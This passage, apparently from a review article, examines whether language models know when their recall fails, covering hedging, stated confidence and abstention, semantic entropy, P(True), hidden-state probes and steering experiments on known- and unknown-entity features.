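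English GPT-2 models, trained on web text, used words of doubt about 4% of the time for both kinds of question. Japanese models trained partly on Wikipedia, where such words are rare, used them less than 1% of the time. When asked to complete a sentence about the population of Mars, the largest GPT-2 model gave 6.6 billion.

Chen and colleagues found that none of the eight models they tested expressed significantly more doubt about unfamiliar questions. The largest has 1.56 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much bigger base models. This finding is safer than their conclusion that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses doubt. The models also differ in language, size and test questions, so comparing them can't establish that conclusion. Some of the question sets had only five items, and the figures for Classical Chinese come from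 seven snapshots of a single training run.

Assistants do somewhat better. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) counted the hedges that models added without being asked, which appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers. A hedge is therefore a good reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is little reassurance, because three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. The hedges separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.56.

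### Reports of a word on the tip of the tongue

These hedges concern whether an answer is right. A model could also report what kind of failure it has had, as people do when they say a word is on the tip of their tongue. Xia and colleagues, who collected words that models missed in 21 attempts, also tested such reports by asking each model to reply with the word, with "TOT" if it felt it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, or with "DK" if it didn't know it. If the reports track memory, models should answer "TOT" more often for missed words that they recognise in a multiple-choice test than for those they don't.

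When the researchers asked the question in a new conversation, a model might answer about the wrong word. One model that could produce "adventure" from its definition gave the first letter as E, apparently because the definition had led it to "escapade" instead. The researchers therefore also asked the question in the conversation where the model had failed, after telling it that its answer was not the intended word.

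An odds ratio compares the two groups of missed words. It is the odds of a "TOT" report for recognised words divided by the odds for unrecognised ones, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 1.06 within the failed conversation (95% interval 0.75 to 1.50) and 0.90 in a new conversation (0.74 to 1.09). If a model said "TOT" for half of the unrecognised words, a ratio of 1.06 would mean it did so for 51% of the recognised ones, and 1.50 would mean 60%. A modest link therefore remains possible within the failed conversation, which is the better version of the test.

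How often a model outputs "TOT" (tip of the tongue) depends far more on its model family than on how well it recalls words. Given 1,503 English definitions, each in a new conversation, Gemma 3 27B responded "TOT" 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. Mistral had failed to produce only about 586 of the words (39%) in 21 attempts, so at least 880 of its "TOT" responses were for words it had produced at least once. The frequency also depends on the setting. Llama 3.1 70B responded "TOT" only 10 times in new conversations, but after the researchers rejected its answer, it did so for 78% of the missed words it could recognise.

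The comparison treats recognition as the sign that a word is in memory, but when given the first letter, models also produced about half of the English words they had failed to recognise. If those words were also in memory, even accurate reports could give a ratio near 1. A more direct test would check whether "TOT" predicts which words models produce after seeing the first letter.

Xia and colleagues also asked models, before they tried to name a word, to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could pick it out of four options. These feeling-of-knowing ratings predicted failures to name the word with AUCs of only 0.50 to 0.59, even when the prompt urged models to use the full range. This isn't quite a fair test, because a model that recognises nearly everything should give high ratings even to words it can't name. But among missed words, the ratings were no better at predicting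 which ones the model would recognise (0.48 to 0.56). These estimates are imprecise because the models had few unrecognised words in English.

### Confidence and the decision to answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence mainly reflects its readiness to stand by its answer, rather than whether the answer is right. Eight models answered questions, mostly multiple-choice, and stated their confidence without knowing that they would have a further decision to make. Each model then saw its answer again and either committed to it, which meant it would go to a fictitious user, or replaced it with "I don't know".

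Kumaran found that models' stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. The AUC was 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. The probabilities that models gave to their answer tokens showed no such difference.

Such a gap can arise even if confidence is an accurate estimate of being right. If a perfectly calibrated model abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, its confidence predicts every decision, for an AUC of 1, but it predicts correctness less well because some answers given with 80% confidence are wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models without reasoning traces, the remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain, with a median AUC of 0.64, but not whether its answer was correct (0.49).

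So stated confidence seems to contain something besides a noisy estimate of being right. This could be a special readiness to commit, but the same model makes both judgements about the same answer, so anything that makes the answer look acceptable, such as a familiar topic, could influence both. The four reasoning models showed a similar gap in 15 of 16 comparisons, but their token probabilities capture less of their uncertainty, which makes the subtraction less convincing. Most questions also came with options, so the results are more about choosing an answer than recalling one.

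### When a wrong answer has a price

A model can be more likely to answer when it is more confident and still answer far too often. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models become more cautious as the penalty for a wrong answer rises, using an open rubric of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is more than 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, only if it is more than 99% confident.

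The models, all from 2025, answered almost every question regardless of the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, GPT-5 mini stated an average confidence of 67%. At penalties of 10 or more, its decisions about whether to answer were consistent with its stated confidence on only 26% of questions. Adding an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

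Wang and colleagues then calculated how each model would score if a program decided whether to answer, by comparing the model's stated confidence with the right threshold. Every model's score rose. GPT-5 mini's, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The researchers take this as a sign that models state useful confidence but don't act on it. However, all ten models still scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The program helped by answering less often, but it still answered too many questions because the models' stated confidence was too high. Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% on average, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points.

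Looking an answer up is often better than abstaining. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models trivia questions and recorded their confidence. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions and offered a search tool. They told the models that the tool was reliable and to use it only if unsure. To be consistent, a model only had to search more often when its confidence was lower, whatever threshold it used. Most models did so to some extent, but the rank correlations were well below 1. For Mistral Small, stated confidence was almost unrelated to the decision to search.

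Pal and colleagues also had models forecast real events and then bet on them at a prediction market's odds. The models often bet against their own forecasts, and even in the most consistent results, at most 79% of bets backed the side the forecast favoured. Nearly all of the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. But the betting prompt gave the market's odds, which the forecasting question had left out. A model might reasonably revise its forecast after seeing them, although the prompt told it to bet in line with its beliefs. The search test doesn't have this problem, because the second conversation added a tool but no new evidence about the answer.

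### A vaguer answer instead of a hedge

The model could also answer the library question without a hedge by being less specific. All ten samples put the opening between 1901 and 1925, so it could say that the library opened in the first quarter of the twentieth century. That answer is true, and a confident tone would be faithful because none of the samples contradicts it. It would satisfy a curious visitor, but someone planning the library's anniversary would need the exact year, which the model could give faithfully only with a hedge.

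Srinivas and colleagues found that Pythia models rarely retreat to less specific answers, but this finding depends on what counts as a retreat. They had a second model judge separately how specific a completion was and whether it followed from the truth. If the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria, "Australia" is less precise but follows from the truth, and so does "a region in Australia", which is also generic. In another test, they offered ready-made generic endings such as "his hometown" and "his birthplace".

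Such endings make the test harder to interpret. People seldom write that a man was born in his birthplace, which is true of everyone, so a base model that imitates ordinary text should give that ending a low probability however little it knows about him. "Australia" would be a far more natural vague answer, but the researchers define a specific completion as one that names a particular entity, and "Australia" seems to meet that definition. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether models fall back on broader but still informative answers.

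Srinivas and colleagues found that the models' activations contained information about whether a name was familiar and how specific the next words would be. They infer that models have the information needed to fall back on a less specific answer but lack a policy that connects the two signals. Post-training could try to teach such a policy, and *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) attempts this. Current scoring gives developers little reason to train for this. For example, AA-Omniscience's net score gives a partially correct answer zero, the same as "I don't know".

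### Saying where the doubt comes from

"I'm not sure" is more useful when the model gives a reason. If the question is unclear, the user can rephrase it, but if the model can't recall the answer, rephrasing may not help and a search would be better. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UA-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell these cases apart. A model must either answer or give one of two labels. "Data Uncertain" means that the question is ambiguous or lacks information, and "Model Uncertain" means that the question has an answer the model can't provide.

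The benchmark has over 3,500 questions on knowledge and mathematics. The answerable knowledge questions normally require a web search and several steps, so models working from memory fail most of them. Ren and colleagues treat "Model Uncertain" as the correct label for any answerable question that the model fails. The label therefore covers facts the model never stored, facts it stored but can't recall, and mistakes in reasoning.

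They report an F1 score for each label, adjusted so that the two groups of questions have equal weight. Here are some of the results for the knowledge questions, in per cent:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 for "Data Uncertain" | F1 for "Model Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 8.8 | 73.1 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 |
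| Qwen3-8B, with thinking | 5.3 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 |

Most models were much better at pointing out problems with a question than at indicating their own inability to answer. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly, but it rarely indicated that it couldn't answer one.

These scores overstate how well the models tell the two cases apart. A program that replied "Model Uncertain" to every question would have a recall of 100% and an adjusted precision of 50%, for an F1 of 67, about the same as GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4's. It would score zero on the other label, so the average of the two labels' F1 scores is more informative. A program that never answered and chose between the labels at random would average 50. GPT-4o averages 72 and Claude 71, which is evidence of a real but limited ability to tell the cases apart. Gemini averages 50.5, mainly because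 it seldom uses "Model Uncertain".

Ren and colleagues report that thinking often makes models worse at attributing their uncertainty. In their figures for "Model Uncertain", the decline is mostly in mathematics. All five Qwen3 pairs scored lower with thinking on the mathematical problems, and the largest model's score fell from 84.8 to zero. On the knowledge questions, three of the five scored higher with thinking, one stayed about the same and only the largest clearly dropped. The researchers suspect that training on reasoning tasks leads models to treat every problem as solvable, and so to attribute the failure to the question when they find no solution. This may matter less when the model lacks a fact.

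### Training for faithful hedging

Training can make models better at attributing their uncertainty. Ren and colleagues rewrote maths problems to make some of them unanswerable, then used reinforcement learning to reward two small Qwen3 models more for choosing the appropriate label than for giving a false answer. Attribution improved in both models without loss of accuracy, and the improvement carried over to the knowledge questions.

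Teaching a model to match its hedges to its own confidence is harder, because the right hedge depends on the model. Suppose a developer writes the training example "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1911". A model that recalls 1911 every time would learn to express doubt it doesn't have. The example may also go out of date, since further training changes what the model can recall. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. One way around it is to resample the model's answers during training and set the hedges by how well the answers agree.

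Yona and colleagues point to promising early results from special prompts, fine-tuning and steering a model's activations, but warn that post-training tends to make models overconfident. Optimizing for the faithfulness score could make this worse, because a model that gives the same wrong year in every sample and always sounds certain scores a perfect 1. Training could therefore raise the score by making answers more uniform instead of making hedges more accurate. Averaging over levels of confidence removes some of this incentive. A stricter safeguard would be to check that training changes the wording but not the spread of sampled answers.

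A model might also learn when hedges usually occur without using any signal about its own memory. Models tend to give wrong answers about rare names, so a rule such as "hedge if the name is rare" would look faithful on many test sets. To check for such a rule, researchers could train a copy of a model on a rare fact the model doesn't know until the copy recalls it reliably, then ask the copy and the original the same question. If hedging depends on memory, only the original should hedge.

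## Signals inside the model that recall is failing

What a model says about its own doubt is a poor guide to its errors, but a developer can also compute a warning from token probabilities, activations or repeated samples. Xia and colleagues compared four such signals in their test of naming words from definitions. They become available at different times:

| Signal | What it measures | When it is available |
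|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | The probability of the token "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the model would recognise the word among four options | Before any answer, after one pass through the network |
| Probe on hidden states | A classifier's estimate, from the activations for the prompt, that the model will fail | Before any answer, after one pass |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | After one answer and a further pass |
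| Entropy over answers | How much repeated answers vary | After 20 sampled answers |

If the signal comes before the model answers, the system can search the web immediately, without generating one or more answers first as the later signals require.

### Entropy over answers

Sok and colleagues used the entropy of a single token to find where an answer goes wrong. Researchers can also compute entropy over whole answers, but then "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different and make the model look uncertain when it isn't. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. A language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question, and if so they go into the same group. The semantic entropy is the same sum as for tokens, −Σ p ln p, with p now the probability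 of a group. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in the group works about as well. Here are three cases with 20 samples:

| Samples | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 18 with one meaning, 2 with another | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| 20 different answers | −20 × 0.05 ln 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 20 identical wrong answers | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |

The method can't distinguish the last case from 20 identical right answers, which also have an entropy of zero. Qwen2.5-72B's answer "isolationism", for example, would score zero. The formula doesn't account for whether answers are true, so a split of 18 to 2 gives 0.33 whether the 18 are right or wrong.

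*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such cases self-consistent errors and counts one only when 15 samples and the greedy answer all have the same wrong meaning. Farquhar and colleagues target errors that change with the random seed, and they say their method doesn't suit consistent errors learned from the training data.

Grouping can also flag correct answers by mistake. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Both were right, but the method put them in separate groups and flagged the answer.

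Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four sets of factual questions and one of maths problems, without supporting passages. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.79, using ten samples per question. Entropy without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.69, P(True) 0.70, and a probe on the final hidden state 0.69. The probe did worse when it was trained on a different set of questions from the one it was tested on.

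The researchers infer that arbitrary errors are a major category, because a method that misses consistent errors beat methods that could in principle catch them. But the probe and P(True) may have been weak at detecting both kinds of error.

### From "is this true?" to "do I know this?"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, introduced a score called P(True). The model proposes an answer, and a new prompt then shows it the question and that answer and asks whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True". Performance mostly improved with size in models of up to 52 billion parameters, and it also improved when the prompt listed several of the model's other answers for comparison.

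Kadavath and colleagues point out that whether a given answer is correct is a question about the world rather than about the model. The model cannot even distinguish its own answer from one somebody else wrote into the prompt. They therefore trained a second score, P(IK), for "I know", which estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Later probes for recall failure make much the same estimate with a simpler classifier.

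P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document that helped to answer the question. This is sensible, but such a document makes a question easier for any model. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that P(IK) might reflect how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model knows the answer.

### What the signals detected in the word test

Xia and colleagues computed all four signals for four models in English and Chinese, which gives eight settings. The table shows the range of AUCs for two tasks. One was to separate words the models failed to name from words they named. The other was to separate the words they failed to name but recognised in the multiple-choice test from those they neither named nor recognised.

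| Signal | Failed or named | Recognised or unrecognised failure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.52–0.70 | Above chance in 3 of 8 settings |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.72–0.84 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Entropy over answers | 0.73–0.81 | 0.46–0.66 |

Every signal detected failure better than chance in every setting, but the ratings that models gave in words stayed close to chance. Signals that need an answer did better than those available before the model answers. This ranking may not hold everywhere. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) found in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* that probes reading the hidden states of the most uncertain tokens beat direct measures of token uncertainty. But their experiments also gave models correct or misleading passages, so they don't test recall alone.

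None of the signals reliably showed which kind of failure had occurred. The probe's AUCs of up to 0.71 were inflated because the researchers had chosen the best layer of the network using the same data on which they scored it. When they chose the layer using only the training data, most of the effect disappeared.

A modest signal could still exist, because each model had only 18 to 41 unrecognised English failures and recognition is an imperfect sign of what a model has stored. For now, a system can use these signals to decide whether an answer needs checking, but not whether another search of the model's memory would help.

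### Three premises

Farquhar and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that models are even better at "knowing what they don't know" than Kadavath and colleagues had argued. For recall, that claim rests on three premises:

1. Some signal computed from the model separates the questions it will fail from those it will answer correctly.
2. The signal tracks failure itself, and not something that often accompanies failure.
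3. The signal depends on the model's own memory, and not only on how hard the question is for any model.

The AUCs above support premise 1 for the models and questions tested. They don't establish the other two premises, because a signal can predict failure well without satisfying either one. They also don't show whether the signal affects what the model says.

### Errors that look like recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, challenge premise 2. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is using what it has learned about the subject of a question. If it has learned little about Brenda Johnston, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", and its activations will show that it had little to draw on. But a model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu is using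 his strong, real association with Chicago, even though the question asks about a different one.

To test this, they had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. They then blocked attention (the mechanism that carries information between tokens) from the person's name and measured how much the probabilities for the answer changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if this change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated error otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

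The table shows how well several detectors separated Llama's errors from its correct answers, as AUCs:

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

A model trained to refuse some questions also treated those that led to associated errors much like those it answered correctly. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly.

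Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. They counted an error as associated only if the name had more influence on it than on the average correct answer, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. As a further check, the researchers corrupted the activations at the name itself, which again affected correct answers and associated errors much more than unassociated errors. But this test largely measures the same thing as the first, because information about the name reaches the answer through attention.

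Learned associations explain most associated errors better than surname copying does, as when a model asked for the name of Brenda Johnston's father reuses "Johnston". Copying should be about as common for obscure people as for famous ones, but associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular group and only 1% of answers about the least popular.

The results support a weaker version of premise 2. The probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about correctness beyond whether the model is using what it knows about the person. Associated errors also made up only 16% of Llama's errors in this test, though the share was about 29% for the most popular people.

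Associated errors may matter most for recall. Facts about famous people were very probably in the training data, so many associated errors may be recall failures, while many unassociated errors may concern facts that the model never stored. If so, the signals work better when the model never stored the fact than when it stored the right answer but gives another. Cheang and colleagues didn't test which facts the models had encoded. Giving the models an article's opening for each associated error, as Calderon and colleagues did, would show which of those facts they had encoded.

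A probe trained on correctness can also pick up the model's own opinion of its answer. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) collected four models' right and wrong answers to maths problems and questions about film actors, then asked each model whether it believed the answers. Lu took the average difference in activations between right and wrong answers in one subject and used it to score answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, wrong answers that the model confidently endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it confidently rejected.

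This doesn't prove that correctness and self-judgement are separate signals. Lu selected cases where the model's judgement was wrong, so any score that draws on the same information should fail there too. But if the activations also held a strong, separate signal of the truth that carried over from one subject to the other, the right answers should have scored higher.

Probes may also learn the content of their training questions. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe for a Llama model beat always predicting the more common outcome by 18.9 percentage points on its own question set and by 15.2 points on others. Probes for the Gemma and Qwen models did worse than that baseline, on average, when tested on a different question set. A probe that works on one set of questions may therefore be a poor measure of recall in general.

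### The model's own memory or a hard question

In the table above, Wikipedia page views predicted unassociated errors almost as well as the probe did, although they contain no information about the model. The problem with premise 3 is that rare facts are hard for every model, so a signal could predict failure just by reflecting how hard a question is.

Xia and colleagues tested this with a predictor that uses no information from the model in question, only the average failure rate of the study's other five models on each word. Its AUCs ranged from 0.86 to 0.93, higher than those of any probe, P(True) or entropy. In Chinese, a simple classifier that used four features, including the word's frequency and length, also beat every probe, with AUCs of 0.73 to 0.75.

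They conclude that most of what the probe reads is shared difficulty. The comparison shows that difficulty alone could explain the probe's success, but not that the probe relies on it. A probe that measures the model's own memory poorly could also lose to a very good measure of difficulty, and this measure draws on 105 attempts by other models. The measure may also capture more than difficulty, because for each Qwen model, three of the other five are also Qwens, and models from one family probably share much of their training data.

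A better test uses questions that one model answers correctly and another doesn't. Suppose two models both succeed or both fail on 80 of 100 questions. A signal that perfectly predicts one model's results will also predict the other's on those 80, so only the remaining 20 can show whether the signal is specific to one model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model reading the same question. On complete sets of factual questions, where pairs of models agreed about 80% of the time, probes using the model's own states had no consistent advantage. On the questions where the two models differed, those probes did better in all nine comparisons. They had no such advantage on maths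 questions.

The advantage for factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits a signal that arises as the network retrieves a fact. But the advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers, for the original three models when Ashuach and colleagues repeated the test with a fourth, larger model added. Their figures imply that the own-state probes scored about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so some were hardly better than chance.

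The figures could be low even if a stronger signal exists. The researchers trained the probes on all questions, and on most of these a probe can do well by detecting how difficult the question is. They then tested the probes only on the questions where difficulty helps least. Some disagreements between the models will also be due to chance, as when both have a 50% chance of recalling the answer.

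The comparison with the other model's states could also exaggerate the advantage of a model's own states. Suppose model B's hidden states reveal whether B will succeed. A and B succeed or fail together on most questions, so a probe trained on B's states to predict A's results learns to use B's success as a sign of A's. On questions where only one of them succeeds, that sign is always wrong and pushes the probe's accuracy below chance. A probe on A's own states could then do better even if those states contained nothing specific to A. This would still require a model-specific signal in B, so the results are evidence that such signals exist, but they don't show how strong the signal is in any one model.

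Other comparisons suggest that the model-specific part is small. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly. That test didn't isolate the questions on which the models differed, so questions that were easy or hard for both could have hidden a small advantage for Llama.

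### An experiment that would separate them

As a first step that needs no new models, researchers could use the data Xia and colleagues have released to check whether adding the probe's score to the other five models' failure rates improves the prediction. If it does, the probe's score contains information that those rates don't, but this information could still be about a kind of difficulty that the other models don't capture.

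A decisive experiment would keep the question the same and change only the model's access to the answer. The biographies on which Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models could be used for this, because the models could answer questions about people whose biographies came in many wordings, but not about people whose biographies they had memorised in a single wording.

Researchers could invent two groups of people and train two copies of a model on biographies of both. One copy would read varied biographies of each person in the first group and a single biography, repeated equally often, of each person in the second. The other copy would get the reverse. Each copy would then have stored every fact but could answer questions about only one group.

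They would train a probe on each copy using questions about some of the people, then compare the two copies' probe scores for questions about the rest. Both copies would get the same wording and names, and would have been exposed to them the same number of times. The copy that fails should have the higher failure score in about half of the pairs if the probes detect only difficulty, and in most of the pairs if they detect the model's own access to the fact.

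A third group of people, who appear in neither copy's training data, would test whether a signal can make the distinction that Xia and colleagues' signals missed. A signal specific to recall failure should differ between facts the model has stored but can't recall and facts it never stored. If the scores were the same for both, the signal would show only that no answer was available.

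## Whether the internal signal decides the answer

A model can contain a clear signal that recall is failing and still make up an answer. The probes in the previous section read information from activations, but activations also contain a lot of information that has no effect on the reply. For instance, a probe could probably recover the number of words in a question about someone's birthday, but that number doesn't determine which date the model gives.

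To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the signal and see whether the reply changes. The commonest method, steering, adds a vector to the activations while the model processes the question:

x_new = x + αd

Here x stands for the activations at one layer, d for a direction associated with some property, such as a name being unfamiliar, and α for the size of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. Researchers can also delete the part of x that lies along d, which tests whether the model relies on the signal, not just whether it responds to it. Pushes in random directions serve as a control, because any large enough push disrupts a model.

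Steering can still mislead. If it changes the signal far more than ever happens naturally, it shows that the model can respond to the signal but not that it normally does. The steered direction may also be so close to the output that it represents the decision itself rather than something that influences it. For example, raising the probability of the words "I don't know" would make any model abstain, whatever it had stored.

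### Declining by default

When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the model, traced this reply to features, which are directions in the model's activations that each respond to one recognisable kind of content. A group of "can't answer" features seemed to be active for any question from a user, so that the model declined by default. For Michael Jordan, features that respond to familiar people and answerable questions suppressed that group, and the model answered "Basketball".

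The researchers tested this account by strengthening or weakening the features:

| Question | Change to the features | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | None | Declines |
| Michael Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes a word that suggests uncertainty |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unknown name" | Still no refusal |
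| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | None | Names a famous paper he didn't write |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually declines |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and his name activated the "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's. That was apparently enough to suppress the model's tendency to decline, even though it failed to name a paper he had written. The features seem to respond to how familiar a name is, which doesn't guarantee that the model can recall a particular fact about the person. This would help explain why Cheang and colleagues found that errors about famous people closely resemble correct recall in a model's internal activity.

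These are individual examples, and the changes had to be large compared with the features' natural strength. The attempt to make the model decline the Jordan question failed, which suggests that the features are only part of the mechanism.

### Features for known and unknown names

Earlier work had found similar features in small open models and measured their effects on more questions. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They scored each feature by

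separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and, for the opposite kind of feature, by the same difference with its sign reversed. The best features worked for all four types of entity and came from the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan" and the film *12 Angry Men*, another to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and deleting the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Deletion is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature, because strengthening a feature meant changing the activations by about twice their own size. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1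 8B.

The autoencoder's training data came from the base model, which has not been trained to decline questions. Ferrando and colleagues infer that pretraining already produced the distinction between known and unknown entities, and that post-training connected it to refusal.

The features also affect recall itself. When a model answers a question about an entity, certain attention heads in its later layers copy facts from the entity's name to the end of the question. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the entity, and strengthening the "known" feature made them attend more. Strengthening "unknown" might therefore make a model decline partly by cutting off its access to the fact.

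If the "known" feature controls access to stored facts, an unfamiliar-looking name could itself cause a recall failure. The labels can't show whether this happens, because the model may have stored facts about an "unknown" entity that it can't retrieve. A direct test would strengthen the feature when the model is asked for facts it has encoded but fails to recall, such as those WikiProfile identifies. If the feature controls access, the model should give more right answers, but if it controls only the willingness to answer, most of the new answers should be wrong.

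The feature has much less effect on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering shifted the balance only slightly.

### Four tests of confidence

Recognizing a name doesn't help a model that is unsure of the particular answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence in the answer determines when a model abstains. They gave 1,000 SimpleQA questions four answer options each and ran the experiment in four phases. Most of the figures below are for GPT-4o.

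In the first phase, the model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on separate questions. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.90.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted these decisions at least nine times as strongly as the question's difficulty, the ease of finding relevant text, or any single measure of its wording. The fitted relation was roughly

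P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.87 × (C − 0.77)))

where C is the confidence from the first phase. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 77%, which Kumaran and colleagues call its implicit threshold. The curve is gradual, however. It gives a 79% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 50% and still a 25% chance at 100%.

Confidence was the best of the predictors tested, but it left most of the decision unexplained. GPT-4o used its confidence much less effectively than it could have when choosing whether to abstain. When it did answer in the second phase, it was right 69% of the time. If confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, a model with an AUC of 0.90 that withheld exactly its least confident 56.6% of answers would get about 94% of the rest right.

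The third phase used steering, which requires access to the activations, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight, and used the difference in average activations between the two sets as the steering direction. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

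It is less clear that the push changed confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two groups by

margin = confidence in the best option − confidence in abstaining

so the direction may partly stand for a preference for option 5. Their further analysis attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to answering. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when option 5 came out on top, and this shift is nearly the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain. The result also fits a readiness to answer, which Kumaran had separately found that stated confidence tracks better than correctness.

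Between the two extremes of steering, the share of questions that Gemma answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, but its accuracy on them rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. Steering therefore made it abstain almost indiscriminately. Building the steering direction from the first phase, where abstaining was impossible, would give a cleaner test of confidence.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions it answered. The threshold at which it was equally likely to do either was, in percentage points,

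T50 = 1.80 × C − 97.6

When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%. At 60% confidence, it reached that point at a threshold of only about 10%. It followed the instruction, but far too cautiously. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models almost entirely ignored the penalty for wrong answers. One difference is that those models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas GPT-4o's prompt stated it.

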